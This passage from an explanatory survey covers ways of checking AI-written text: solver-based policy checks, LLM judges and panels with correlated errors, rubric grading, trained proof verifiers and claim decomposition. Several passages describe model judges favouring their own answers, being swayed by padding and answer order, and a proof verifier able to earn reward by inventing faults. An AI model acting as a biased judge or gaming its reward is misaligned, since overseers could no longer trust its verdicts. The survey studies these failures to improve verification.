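Refund policies and eligibility rules suit a solver because they consist largely of "if … then" statements. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper by the service's developers (An, Bayless and colleagues), describes the method using a park's admission fees as an example.

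Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax is added to the total. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. The obvious calculation gives the same answer. The low-season price of $37.50 less 40% is $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75.

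Language models first translate the policy into variables and rules, such as "if it is the low season, the fee is 0.75 times the base fee", which a person can inspect and correct. Three language models then translate the question and answer into a premise (a senior, low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (no entry). The solver marks the answer valid if the premise and the rules together entail the conclusion, and invalid if they contradict it.

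Here they do neither, and the solver returns a counterexample. Visitors may pay up to half the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using them reduces the senior discount to 25%, which makes the fee $38.125. The senior covers $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash, for a total of $35.34 after tax, and so can get in after all. Two Claude models, both now old, had judged the chatbot's answer valid.

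AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS repeated the figure in June 2026. In the research paper, An and colleagues report a less favorable result from testing the service three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents and comparing it with LLM judges.

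| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Three LLM judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| One LLM judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

The service approved only 15% of the correct answers, and about one approval in 18 was wrong. The paper's headline figure is 99.4% "soundness", the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not among the ten wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%. The service's accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42%, so the advertised 99% is hard to reconcile with this test unless it means something like soundness.

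The single judge approved more than three times as many correct answers as the solver, and its approvals were almost as reliable. An and colleagues defend the solver's stricter approach because a false approval can do real harm in a regulated industry, while an unapproved answer can be revised or passed to a member of staff. That is reasonable, but the solver's main advantage seems to be that it supplies the rules and counterexamples behind a verdict, which a person can check.

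The policy translations in that test were also uncorrected. In a small case study of an airline's refund policy, after people spent several hours correcting the formal rules, correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44 and wrong approvals fell from two to zero. Some of the benefit of formalisation may come simply from making a rule precise. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that checks contracts against company rules, reports that rewriting vague rules as explicit conditions raised accuracy from 76% to 84% even when a language model made the decision.

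A verdict of "valid" covers only what the formal rules can express. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service might approve the claim.

### Does the formula mean what the text meant?

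All of these solvers depend on a correct translation. The airline's policy stated early on that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it listed exceptions much later. The automatic translation didn't connect the two passages, so it made passengers who were denied boarding both eligible and ineligible for a refund. The solver exposed this mistake because the two rules contradicted each other, but many mistranslations cause no contradiction.

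One precaution is to translate more than once and compare the results. Amazon's service has three models translate each answer and approves it only if the translations agree. Compared with a single translation, requiring agreement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also cut correct ones from 317 to 169, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. The three models may misread a sentence in the same way, and the solver tests all three translations against the same formal policy, so agreement can't reveal mistakes in the policy.

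In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check a formula translated from English by having a model translate it back into English and then formalise that English again. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent, and a mismatch helps to locate the faulty step. Disagreement between translations can also expose a fault in the original text. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this idea to software for medical devices. "Stop the pump if the pressure is too high for five seconds" could mean five seconds in a row or five in total, and two translations that differ on this would alert the engineer to the ambiguity.

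Mathematicians have the same problem when they write statements in Lean, which is where it has been measured best. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) cites a test in which an AI agent wrote 227 graduate-level statements in Lean. Lean accepted 87% of them as well formed, but only 58% meant the same as the original text.

Che and colleagues compared two ways of catching such errors on 1,527 statements with known labels. An LLM judge that checked each formal statement against the informal one was right 84.5% of the time and missed about 13% of the unfaithful statements. It did much worse on the graduate-level statements, where only 40 of its 78 flags were correct.

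The other way uses Lean without the informal text. Lean can search for a counterexample to the statement. It can also test whether the conditions contradict one another, as in "n is below 3 and above 5", since such a theorem is true only because no case meets its conditions. These two tests flagged 47 statements, 45 of them correctly. Also flagging statements with an unnecessary condition gave 85 flags, of which 75 were correct. The two flags counted as wrong in the first set may not be errors, because both statements are false when n is zero, although their human label was "faithful".

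But this evidence caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were, in the paper's words, "true, consistent and about the wrong thing", an error nobody can detect without reading the original.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) propose using two formulas, one that may be too strict and one that may be too lenient, instead of seeking a single perfect one. For example, the airline's policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but leaves it unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway qualify. The airline can safely pay anyone who was delayed at least five hours and did not travel, because that is sufficient on either reading. Both readings also require a delay of at least five hours, so the airline can safely refuse a delay claim from anyone with a shorter one. A passenger who travelled after a six-hour delay meets the necessary condition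 but not the sufficient one, so a person has to decide.

Acar and Goldweber used Lean to check the proofs behind their method. For ordinary text, though, a language model decides whether a formula is sufficient or necessary, so the guarantee holds only if that model never accepts a false entailment.

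## How far can language models be trusted as judges, alone or in panels?

Solvers and database look-ups leave most of a typical briefing unchecked. Developers usually use an LLM judge for the rest, because it can read any kind of claim and nearly always returns a verdict.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In single grading, the judge gives one text a score or a verdict, which for the drug B passage might be "4 out of 5" or "supported". In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two texts. Developers often rank models this way, but it doesn't show whether a hospital manager's briefing is right, because the better of two briefings may still be wrong. In rubric grading, the judge marks each criterion on a given list as met or not met. One criterion might be "gives the absolute reduction in risk as well as the relative one".

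In any of these formats, the judge may get the cited sources or only the text. With only the text, it has to rely on what it learned in training, which may contain the same mistakes as the text.

### Cost, speed and agreement with people

LLM judges are cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three low-priced models decide whether chatbot replies to health questions met criteria that physicians had validated. The 406 verdicts cost $0.23 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and $1.56 from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, less than half a cent each. Luna finished all 5,003 verdicts in the study, on subjects from chemistry to essay writing, in about 14 minutes. Jev, a newer kind of judge that returns only a probability for each permitted answer, did them all for about six cents. It was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

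Language models often agree reasonably well with people when judging. On the health criteria, Luna matched the physicians' majority label 70% of the time and Gemini 80%. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, a judge agreed with three legal experts on 79% of rubric items on average, with a kappa of 0.59. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges with human annotators. On 200 technical-support answers, the best judge had a kappa of 0.62, against 0.56 for the humans. But on a broad set of answer comparisons, the best judge reached 0.75 and the humans 0.92.

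Some judges are also consistent, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on a system that writes rubrics automatically, found that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97% of criteria across eight runs.

High agreement with human ratings doesn't prove that a judge has checked anything. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's data sets contains answers to everyday questions, which people rated for factuality, formality and amount of information. Luna matched the ratings 71.6% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched them 68.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On another data set, always predicting the most common rating was right 60% of the time, more often than any of the three LLM judges. These rules had an unfair advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same data. Still, like the lazy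 checker in the first section, they don't check any claims, so a judge ought to beat them easily.

### Faults of single judges

When a language model compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict. Yang and colleagues gave eight judges 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, then swapped the order within each pair. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7, the most accurate judge on another of the study's data sets, still changed 14.7%.

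If one answer in a pair is better, a judge that changes its verdict when the answers switch places must be wrong in one of the two orders. A 14.7% flip rate alone therefore lowers a judge's accuracy by about seven points, averaged over both orders. A developer can run every comparison in both orders and keep only the verdicts that match, but this takes twice the compute and leaves the other pairs undecided.

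Judges also reward length. Yang and colleagues padded answers with innocuous filler and measured how far this swayed the judges. Their measure of bias was 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for the MiniMax models. They didn't test whether a confident tone has a similar effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long responses still got high scores when the researchers attached them to unrelated questions.

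Ansari and colleagues measured whether judges favour their own answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. If the other seven judges ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias was two places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. A grading rubric didn't remove the bias, and telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was between 0.5 and 0.6 places.

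This design compares verdicts on the same answer, so a model can't appear biased merely because it writes better answers. The same training produced both the answer and the judge, so the bias may arise because both reflect the same medical opinions, rather than because the model prefers its own work. If a model recommends the wrong drug, it will probably accept that recommendation when it acts as the judge.

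Judging a model's responses with another model from the same company may not prevent self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to pass responses from their own model family more often. It compared overall failure rates, where a small preference would be harder to see than in a full ranking.

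Verdicts also depend on which judge a developer chooses. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, a different model came first on each of the three sets of pairwise comparisons. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 judge with one nearly 20 times as large improved accuracy a lot on the tricky pairs but lowered it from 77.9% to 76.9% on one of the other sets.

LLM judges also have no standard level of strictness, so a developer can't correct for leniency with one fixed adjustment. The judges in *CalibratedRubric* (2026) gave positive labels 56% to 63% of the time, while people gave them 47% of the time on the same set. But Rao and Callison-Burch found LLM judges far too harsh on essays by learners of English. People put 36% of the ratings in the top two of five levels, while none of the three judges put more than about 4% there.

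The wording of the instructions also affects a judge's accuracy. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with three prompts for checking proofs written in ordinary language. A strict step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27%, because the model rejected many correct proofs. A claim that "an LLM judge found 92% of the statements supported" therefore means little unless readers know the model, the prompt and how that combination performs on labelled examples.

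### Why a panel should help

A majority vote among several judges can be more accurate than a single judge if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the judges err independently. The majority of three judges is right 78% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 90% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the accuracy of such a majority approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, as long as each is better than chance. If all the judges make the same mistakes, however, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

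Most panels are somewhere in between, and the effective number of votes measures where. Write each judge's record as a list, with 1 for every wrong verdict and 0 for every right one. Let φ (phi) be the average correlation between two judges' lists, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each list has variance v, the average of k lists has variance

v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

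The average of n independent lists would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. The formula gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

So the nine judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would hardly help. Five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, a hundred are equivalent to 2.52, and a panel of any size stays below 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

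These judges were each wrong about 32% of the time. Because their errors had a correlation of 0.391, when one judge is wrong, another is wrong about 59% of the time.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, which resembled checking a claim against evidence, each judge saw two short sentences and decided whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli used their majority vote as the reference label.

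Kohli then repeated the test with other sentence pairs, with a task where judges choose which of two explanations fits a story better, and with RewardBench, where they pick the better of two chatbot answers. A simulation estimated how accurate each panel would have been if its judges had made the same kinds of error independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
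|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on the main task, which is within the noise, and did worse than its best member on the other three. The simulation accounts for some items being harder than others, so shared difficulty doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

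Comparing a panel with the best single judge is a little unfair, because nobody can tell which judge is best without labelled data. On the main task, the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points less than the panel. A panel is therefore a reasonable hedge for a developer who has no labels and might otherwise pick a poor judge.

More complex ways of combining the votes made little difference. Dawid-Skene, an established method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, scored 70.7% on the main task. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy scored 72.2%, even though it used the reference labels to set the weights. Across the four tasks, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Another method, which weights judges to minimise their shared error, closed 21% of the gap on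 RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on the explanations task.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between the two OpenAI models. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

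A unanimous vote is useful evidence, but much weaker than it looks. On the main task, the nine judges were right on 90.9% of the 319 pairs where they all agreed. Nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong (Kohli puts the expected error rate at about 0.02%), but these nine were on 29 pairs. When the judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A split vote is therefore a good reason to have a person check a claim, but a unanimous vote isn't enough to publish it when a mistake would be dangerous. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to panels that judge facts without seeing sources. It estimates how often the judges miss the same corrupted claims and has risky acceptances checked against evidence.

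These results are seriously limited because the texts were only a sentence or two long, unlike a briefing with citations, and the judges were models from 2024 and 2025.

People also disagree about the labels. For example, if the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the second is "The man is a musician," some people will say the first entails the second and others will say it isn't certain. If 52 of 100 people choose "entailed" and all nine judges choose the other answer, Kohli's method counts nine correlated errors, though nobody has made a clear mistake. This inflates the correlation, but probably not by much. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and RewardBench, which has fixed right answers, gave the lowest figure in the table.

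### Later panels

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 judges on the same three inference tasks and found that they amounted to 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. When the aim was to reproduce the spread of human opinion instead of one correct label, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels per item.

They also improved small panels. Starting with the five or seven most accurate judges, they removed one or two that made the same mistakes as the others and put in weaker judges that made different mistakes. This raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and finding the right swap takes labelled data.

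*SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-judge juries that could be formed from its five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, and needed three times as many model calls.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a similar comparison with much newer models in September 2026. They combined the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash into a jury, taking the majority on yes-or-no criteria and the middle rating on scales. The jury didn't significantly beat the best single judge on any of nine data sets, and it was significantly worse on three. On the health criteria it trailed Gemini by 2.2 points, a gap that could be due to chance. They picked the best single judge using the same data as the comparison, which again favours that judge.

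Their study examined 12 verdicts on the health criteria that Jev got wrong with high confidence. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 32 of 36 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced about 10 matches. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 verdicts, so disagreement among physicians can't explain the similarity.

But some of the errors that judges share are really mistakes in the human labels. One answer in the everyday-questions data included the false claim that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of the three human raters gave the answer top marks for accuracy, while all the judges rated it only partially accurate, so the scoring counted every judge as wrong. A high correlation between judges' errors can therefore partly reflect agreement on the truth, and anyone who measures it should check a sample of the disputed items.

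### Grading against a rubric

A common reply is that judges do badly because developers ask them vague questions. A rubric replaces "Is this good medical advice?" with narrow questions that depend less on the judge's taste.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics from real cases that physicians answered in online medical communities. A language model turns the physician's reply into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer identifies norovirus as the likely cause. Some criteria describe mistakes, such as suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, and a second model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. Negative scores are set to zero.

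Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for naming norovirus, 4 for recommending fluids and −8 for suggesting antibiotics. An answer that does all three scores

(6 + 4 − 8) / (6 + 4) = 0.2

A judge that grades on overall impression might well have rated it highly, since two of its three points are right.

To test the method, two physicians graded answers to 50 cases. The rubric scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for the scores GPT-4.1 gave the same answers for general quality. On individual criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at an F1 of 0.76, where 1 is perfect, and the physicians agreed with each other at 0.89.

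This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. With 50 cases, the 95% interval is roughly 0.31 to 0.71 for the rubric grader's correlation and −0.02 to 0.50 for the plain judge's. The physicians and the rubric grader also appear to have scored the answers with the same criteria, which the plain judge never saw. Part of the rubric grader's improvement may therefore come from measuring the same thing as the physicians.

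A bigger problem for verification is that Yan and colleagues write the rubric before anyone sees the answer, so it covers only the facts and mistakes that a person or model predicted. An answer that names norovirus, recommends fluids and then invents a drug interaction may still get full marks. A rubric is good for testing whether a text contains what it should, but it can't list every false claim the text might contain.

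Clearer criteria don't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people. *CalibratedRubric* instead discarded the criteria on which judges tended to disagree, which raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on one benchmark. However, the judges then no longer check whatever the discarded criteria covered.

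### Stronger and more specialised judges

Some of these faults shrink as models improve. Among the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested on tricky pairs, the more accurate ones changed far fewer verdicts when the order was reversed.

Shared mistakes seem harder to eliminate. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their tests with a more expensive model from each company, and juries still didn't significantly beat the best single judge. On a wider sample of 84 confident errors by Jev, the expensive models gave the same wrong answer in 95% of their verdicts, compared with the 52% expected if errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite Goel and colleagues, who found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. None of these studies tested a judge as new as GPT-6 Astra. Such a judge will probably make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to expect a second judge of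 the same generation to catch those that remain.

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language rather than in Lean. Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The model had to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' score, and its reward was larger the closer its prediction was.

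The verifier could still earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. So experts also graded the verifier's fault reports, and the researchers used those grades to train a second model that checks whether the reported faults exist. When they added its verdict to the reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second model itself.

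Shao and colleagues then had a model write and revise proofs, running 64 checks on each one, until a proof passed them all or the model ran out of attempts. Human experts graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For every problem it fully solved, the proof had passed all 64 checks.

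Repeated checks by one model are useful here because a single report of a fault is enough to send a proof back for revision, even if the other 63 reports miss it. This rule causes more false alarms than a majority vote would, which is why the second model is important. A fault that the verifier never detects will still pass all 64 checks.

This is less certain to work for medical or policy texts. A proof contains nearly everything needed to judge it, but checking "drug B cut strokes by 30%" requires a trial report that the judge may not have. Mathematicians also agree about proofs more often than physicians agree about treatment, so expert grades for medical advice would be a noisier training signal.

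Panels can help if their members do different jobs. Naik and colleagues studied why small models accept flawed proofs and found two common reasons. Sometimes the model repeats the faulty reasoning and approves it. At other times it silently fills a gap in the proof and judges the repaired version. They make use of the second habit in one of their prompts, which instructs the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any repair.

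The final panel makes 12 calls to the same model. Five use a general grading prompt, and the other seven use specialised prompts, for example to check each step in turn or whether a theorem applies. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it. On one set of proofs, the panel raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model, from 75.5% to 85.2%, matching that of much larger models.

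This is consistent with Kohli's results, because Kohli's judges all answered the same question, while Naik and colleagues asked different ones and tuned the prompts and the threshold on human-graded proofs. For a policy briefing, one call could compare each number with its source, another could look for other explanations for each causal claim, and a third could look for harms that the briefing leaves out. That seems more promising than putting one general question to nine models, but somebody would first have to label enough briefings to determine how many calls should have to agree.

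## Does splitting a text into small claims make it easier to check?

An LLM judge that reads a whole briefing and returns "mostly accurate" doesn't show which statement is wrong. The usual remedy is decomposition, in which a language model splits the text into sub-claims and a checker gives each one its own verdict. Readers can then see which sub-claim failed and look at the evidence for it. Studies disagree on whether decomposition makes the verdicts more or less accurate.

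### The steps

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system that prepares a text for checking. A language model first selects the sentences that contain something checkable and cuts out the rest. The model would probably keep the trial result from the drug B passage and drop "Hospitals should switch to drug B".

The model then looks for ambiguity. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, the model rewrites the sentence to say that each did one. If the context doesn't settle which is meant, Claimify discards the whole sentence. It discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending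 on the language model. A tool built this way should show readers the discarded sentences, since nobody has checked them.

Finally, the model splits each remaining sentence and restores missing context, so that every sub-claim makes sense on its own. Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", which lets readers see what the model added. The first sentence of the drug B passage might become:

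1. A trial compared drug B with drug A.
2. The trial had 1,200 patients.
3. In the trial, drug B cut strokes by 30% compared with drug A.

A checker compares each sub-claim with evidence, and a program combines the verdicts. The program can report the share of sub-claims that are supported, or it can fail the whole sentence if any sub-claim is unsupported.

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but also "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They ran four splitting methods on the same 396 chatbot answers, and the number of sub-claims they analysed ranged from about 7,400 to 27,700 depending on the method. This makes scores from different methods hard to compare.

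### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, established this approach. It splits a text, originally a biography, into atomic facts and checks them against Wikipedia. The result is factual precision, the share of sub-claims that are supported. With S supported and U unsupported sub-claims,

P = S / (S + U)

An easy way to get high precision is to write very little. SAFE, published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, addresses this with a target number of facts, K. It keeps FActScore's splitting instructions with some additions, resolves pronouns and vague references in a separate step, and searches Google for evidence. Its recall is R = S / K, capped at 1, and its final score combines the two:

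F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose K is 64. An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported sub-claims has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.625, so it scores 0.70. An answer with 10 supported sub-claims and no unsupported ones has perfect precision but a recall of 0.16, so it scores 0.27.

That penalty is reasonable for "tell me about the French Revolution" but not for "what is the maximum daily dose?", where a correct answer with one sub-claim would score 0.03. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) also object to setting K to the median number of claims from a group of models, because the target then depends on the models under test. And F1@K doesn't depend on which facts an answer contains, so an answer with 64 true but useless sub-claims would score 1.

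VeriScore, which Song and colleagues published in 2024, extracts only checkable claims and keeps details such as times and places attached to them. It splits the text and restores context in a single step. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, VeriScore's sub-claims covered only 56% of the checkable pieces of information in the text, against 87% for SAFE. But SAFE also turned about three-quarters of the uncheckable material into sub-claims, while VeriScore did so with only 3%. Claimify did well on both measures, at 88% and 11%, though its designers also designed the test and used a language model to grade it.

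### What gets lost in the split

Splitting can remove words that a claim needs. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) found that FActScore-style splitting dropped the "1,000" from a claim about a period of 1,000 years. In another claim, it turned what people "said they thought" into a statement of what they believed. Medical advice is full of words like these. For example, cutting "without kidney disease" from "Drug B is safe for adults without kidney disease" extends the claim to adults who have kidney disease.

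It is hard to tell from a sub-claim alone whether it has enough context. Under the annotation guideline in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), an atomic fact is incomplete if it is unclear without additional context. But a sub-claim can be clear even when it has lost important context. Metropolitansky and Larson give an example similar to "Miller has been described as an architect", where the original sentence called Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search might find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the checker would then accept the sub-claim based on evidence about the wrong person.

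They therefore tested whether missing context changes the verdict. For each sub-claim, they wrote a second version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for both versions, and compared the results. Across the four splitting methods, missing context changed the verdict for 11.5% to 13.5% of sub-claims. A language model gave the verdicts, so some of those changes are probably noise.

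Restoring context can also introduce mistakes. Suppose a report reads, "The trial compared drug B with drug A. It caused more bleeding in older patients." If the splitting model replaces "it" with "drug A" when the author meant drug B, the checker will check a claim that isn't in the report. About 11% of the sub-claims from one method, DnD, did not follow from the original text, compared with 1% for Claimify and VeriScore.

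*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) introduces DnD and describes the problem it addresses. Splitting isolates a fact, but restoring its context brings other facts back in, so it is unclear which part the checker should verify. With DnD, the checker judges the sub-claim in light of its context instead of treating the enlarged sentence as one claim.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) formally separates the core of a claim from its qualifiers. For example, it stores "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" as a triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with the date and the exclusion attached as qualifiers. The checker sees the whole claim but marks each part separately, so a claim with a wrong date loses one point out of three instead of being marked entirely wrong. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human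 scores by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore.

Partial credit is a sensible way to measure a model's average accuracy, but it can be a bad guide to action. If a text gives the right dose of a drug but wrongly says to take it four times a day, TriQua might score the claim as half right, even though a patient who followed it could be poisoned.

Splitting can also easily lose the relations between facts. Tran and colleagues instruct their splitting model to turn "A because B" into A and B. "Strokes fell because patients took drug B" then becomes "Strokes fell" and "Patients took drug B", which can both be true even if the drug did nothing. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, avoid this by having the model list causal, temporal and other relations before splitting a sentence,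 then keep them in the sub-claims. This is clearly better, but the sub-claim that states the causal relation is about as hard to check as the original sentence.

Trivial sub-claims inflate factual precision. If one of three sub-claims about a trial is false, precision is 67%. Adding "Drug A is a drug", "Drug B is a drug" and "The trial had patients" raises it to 83%, although the text is no more accurate. TriQua counts repeated facts only once, which prevents some padding, but not this kind, because the three added facts are all different.

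The drug B passage shows several of these problems. If the trial report gives the same numbers, all three sub-claims listed above pass and factual precision is 100%. But none of them includes the trial's wide margin of error or the extra bleeding described in earlier sections, and the selection step has removed the recommendation, which depends on both.

### Combining the verdicts

Even a good checker makes some mistakes, and splitting gives it more opportunities. If it judges each sub-claim correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges all five sub-claims of a sentence correctly is

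0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

With 20 sub-claims, the chance is 36%. Errors that share a cause, such as one misleading document, tend to occur in the same sentences, so more sentences would contain no errors.

Under the strict rule, most of these mistakes are false alarms. A true sentence with five sub-claims passes only if the checker accepts all five, so it fails 23% of the time. If one of the five is false, the sentence passes only about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁴), because the checker has to miss the false sub-claim and accept the four true ones. In a long policy briefing, the false alarms could make the real errors hard to find, especially since the audit in the first section found VeriScore's "unsupported" verdicts much less reliable than its "supported" ones.

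A less strict rule has the opposite weakness. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) combines the checker's scores with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low values, and passes a text if the result is above 0.5. Suppose four sub-claims score 0.95 and the fifth scores 0.3. The harmonic mean is 0.66, so the text passes even though the checker scored one sub-claim as probably unsupported. For a reader who wants to correct a briefing, a list of the doubtful sub-claims is more useful than any combined verdict.

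### Does splitting make the verdicts more accurate?

Hu and colleagues found that whether splitting helps depends on the checker. On claims taken from Wikipedia, FActScore-style splitting raised balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% for AlignScore, a weak checker, but lowered it from 80.0% to 71.1% for MiniCheck, a stronger one.

They explain this as a trade-off. A sub-claim is usually easier to check than the whole text, but splitting adds errors of its own and requires more searches, each of which may return irrelevant or distracting material. In their model,

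accuracy without splitting = A(whole) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(part) × (1 − E)

Here A is the checker's accuracy when nothing else goes wrong, e is the chance of a search error, and E is the combined chance of errors from splitting and from all the searches. Suppose e is 10% and E is 20%. If a weak checker correctly judges 60% of whole texts and 80% of parts, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 54% to 64%. If a strong checker correctly judges 90% of whole texts and 95% of parts, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 81% to 76%.

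The model also predicts that splitting should help more with longer texts. To test this, Hu and colleagues joined each Wikipedia claim to the sentences before it. MiniCheck did 0.1 to 1.0 points better with splitting on these longer texts, after doing 3 to 9 points worse with it on the original claims. This is weak evidence, because accuracy without splitting had dropped to 55.5%, close to guessing. Hu and colleagues also gave each longer text the original claim's label, even though the added sentences might contain unsupported claims.

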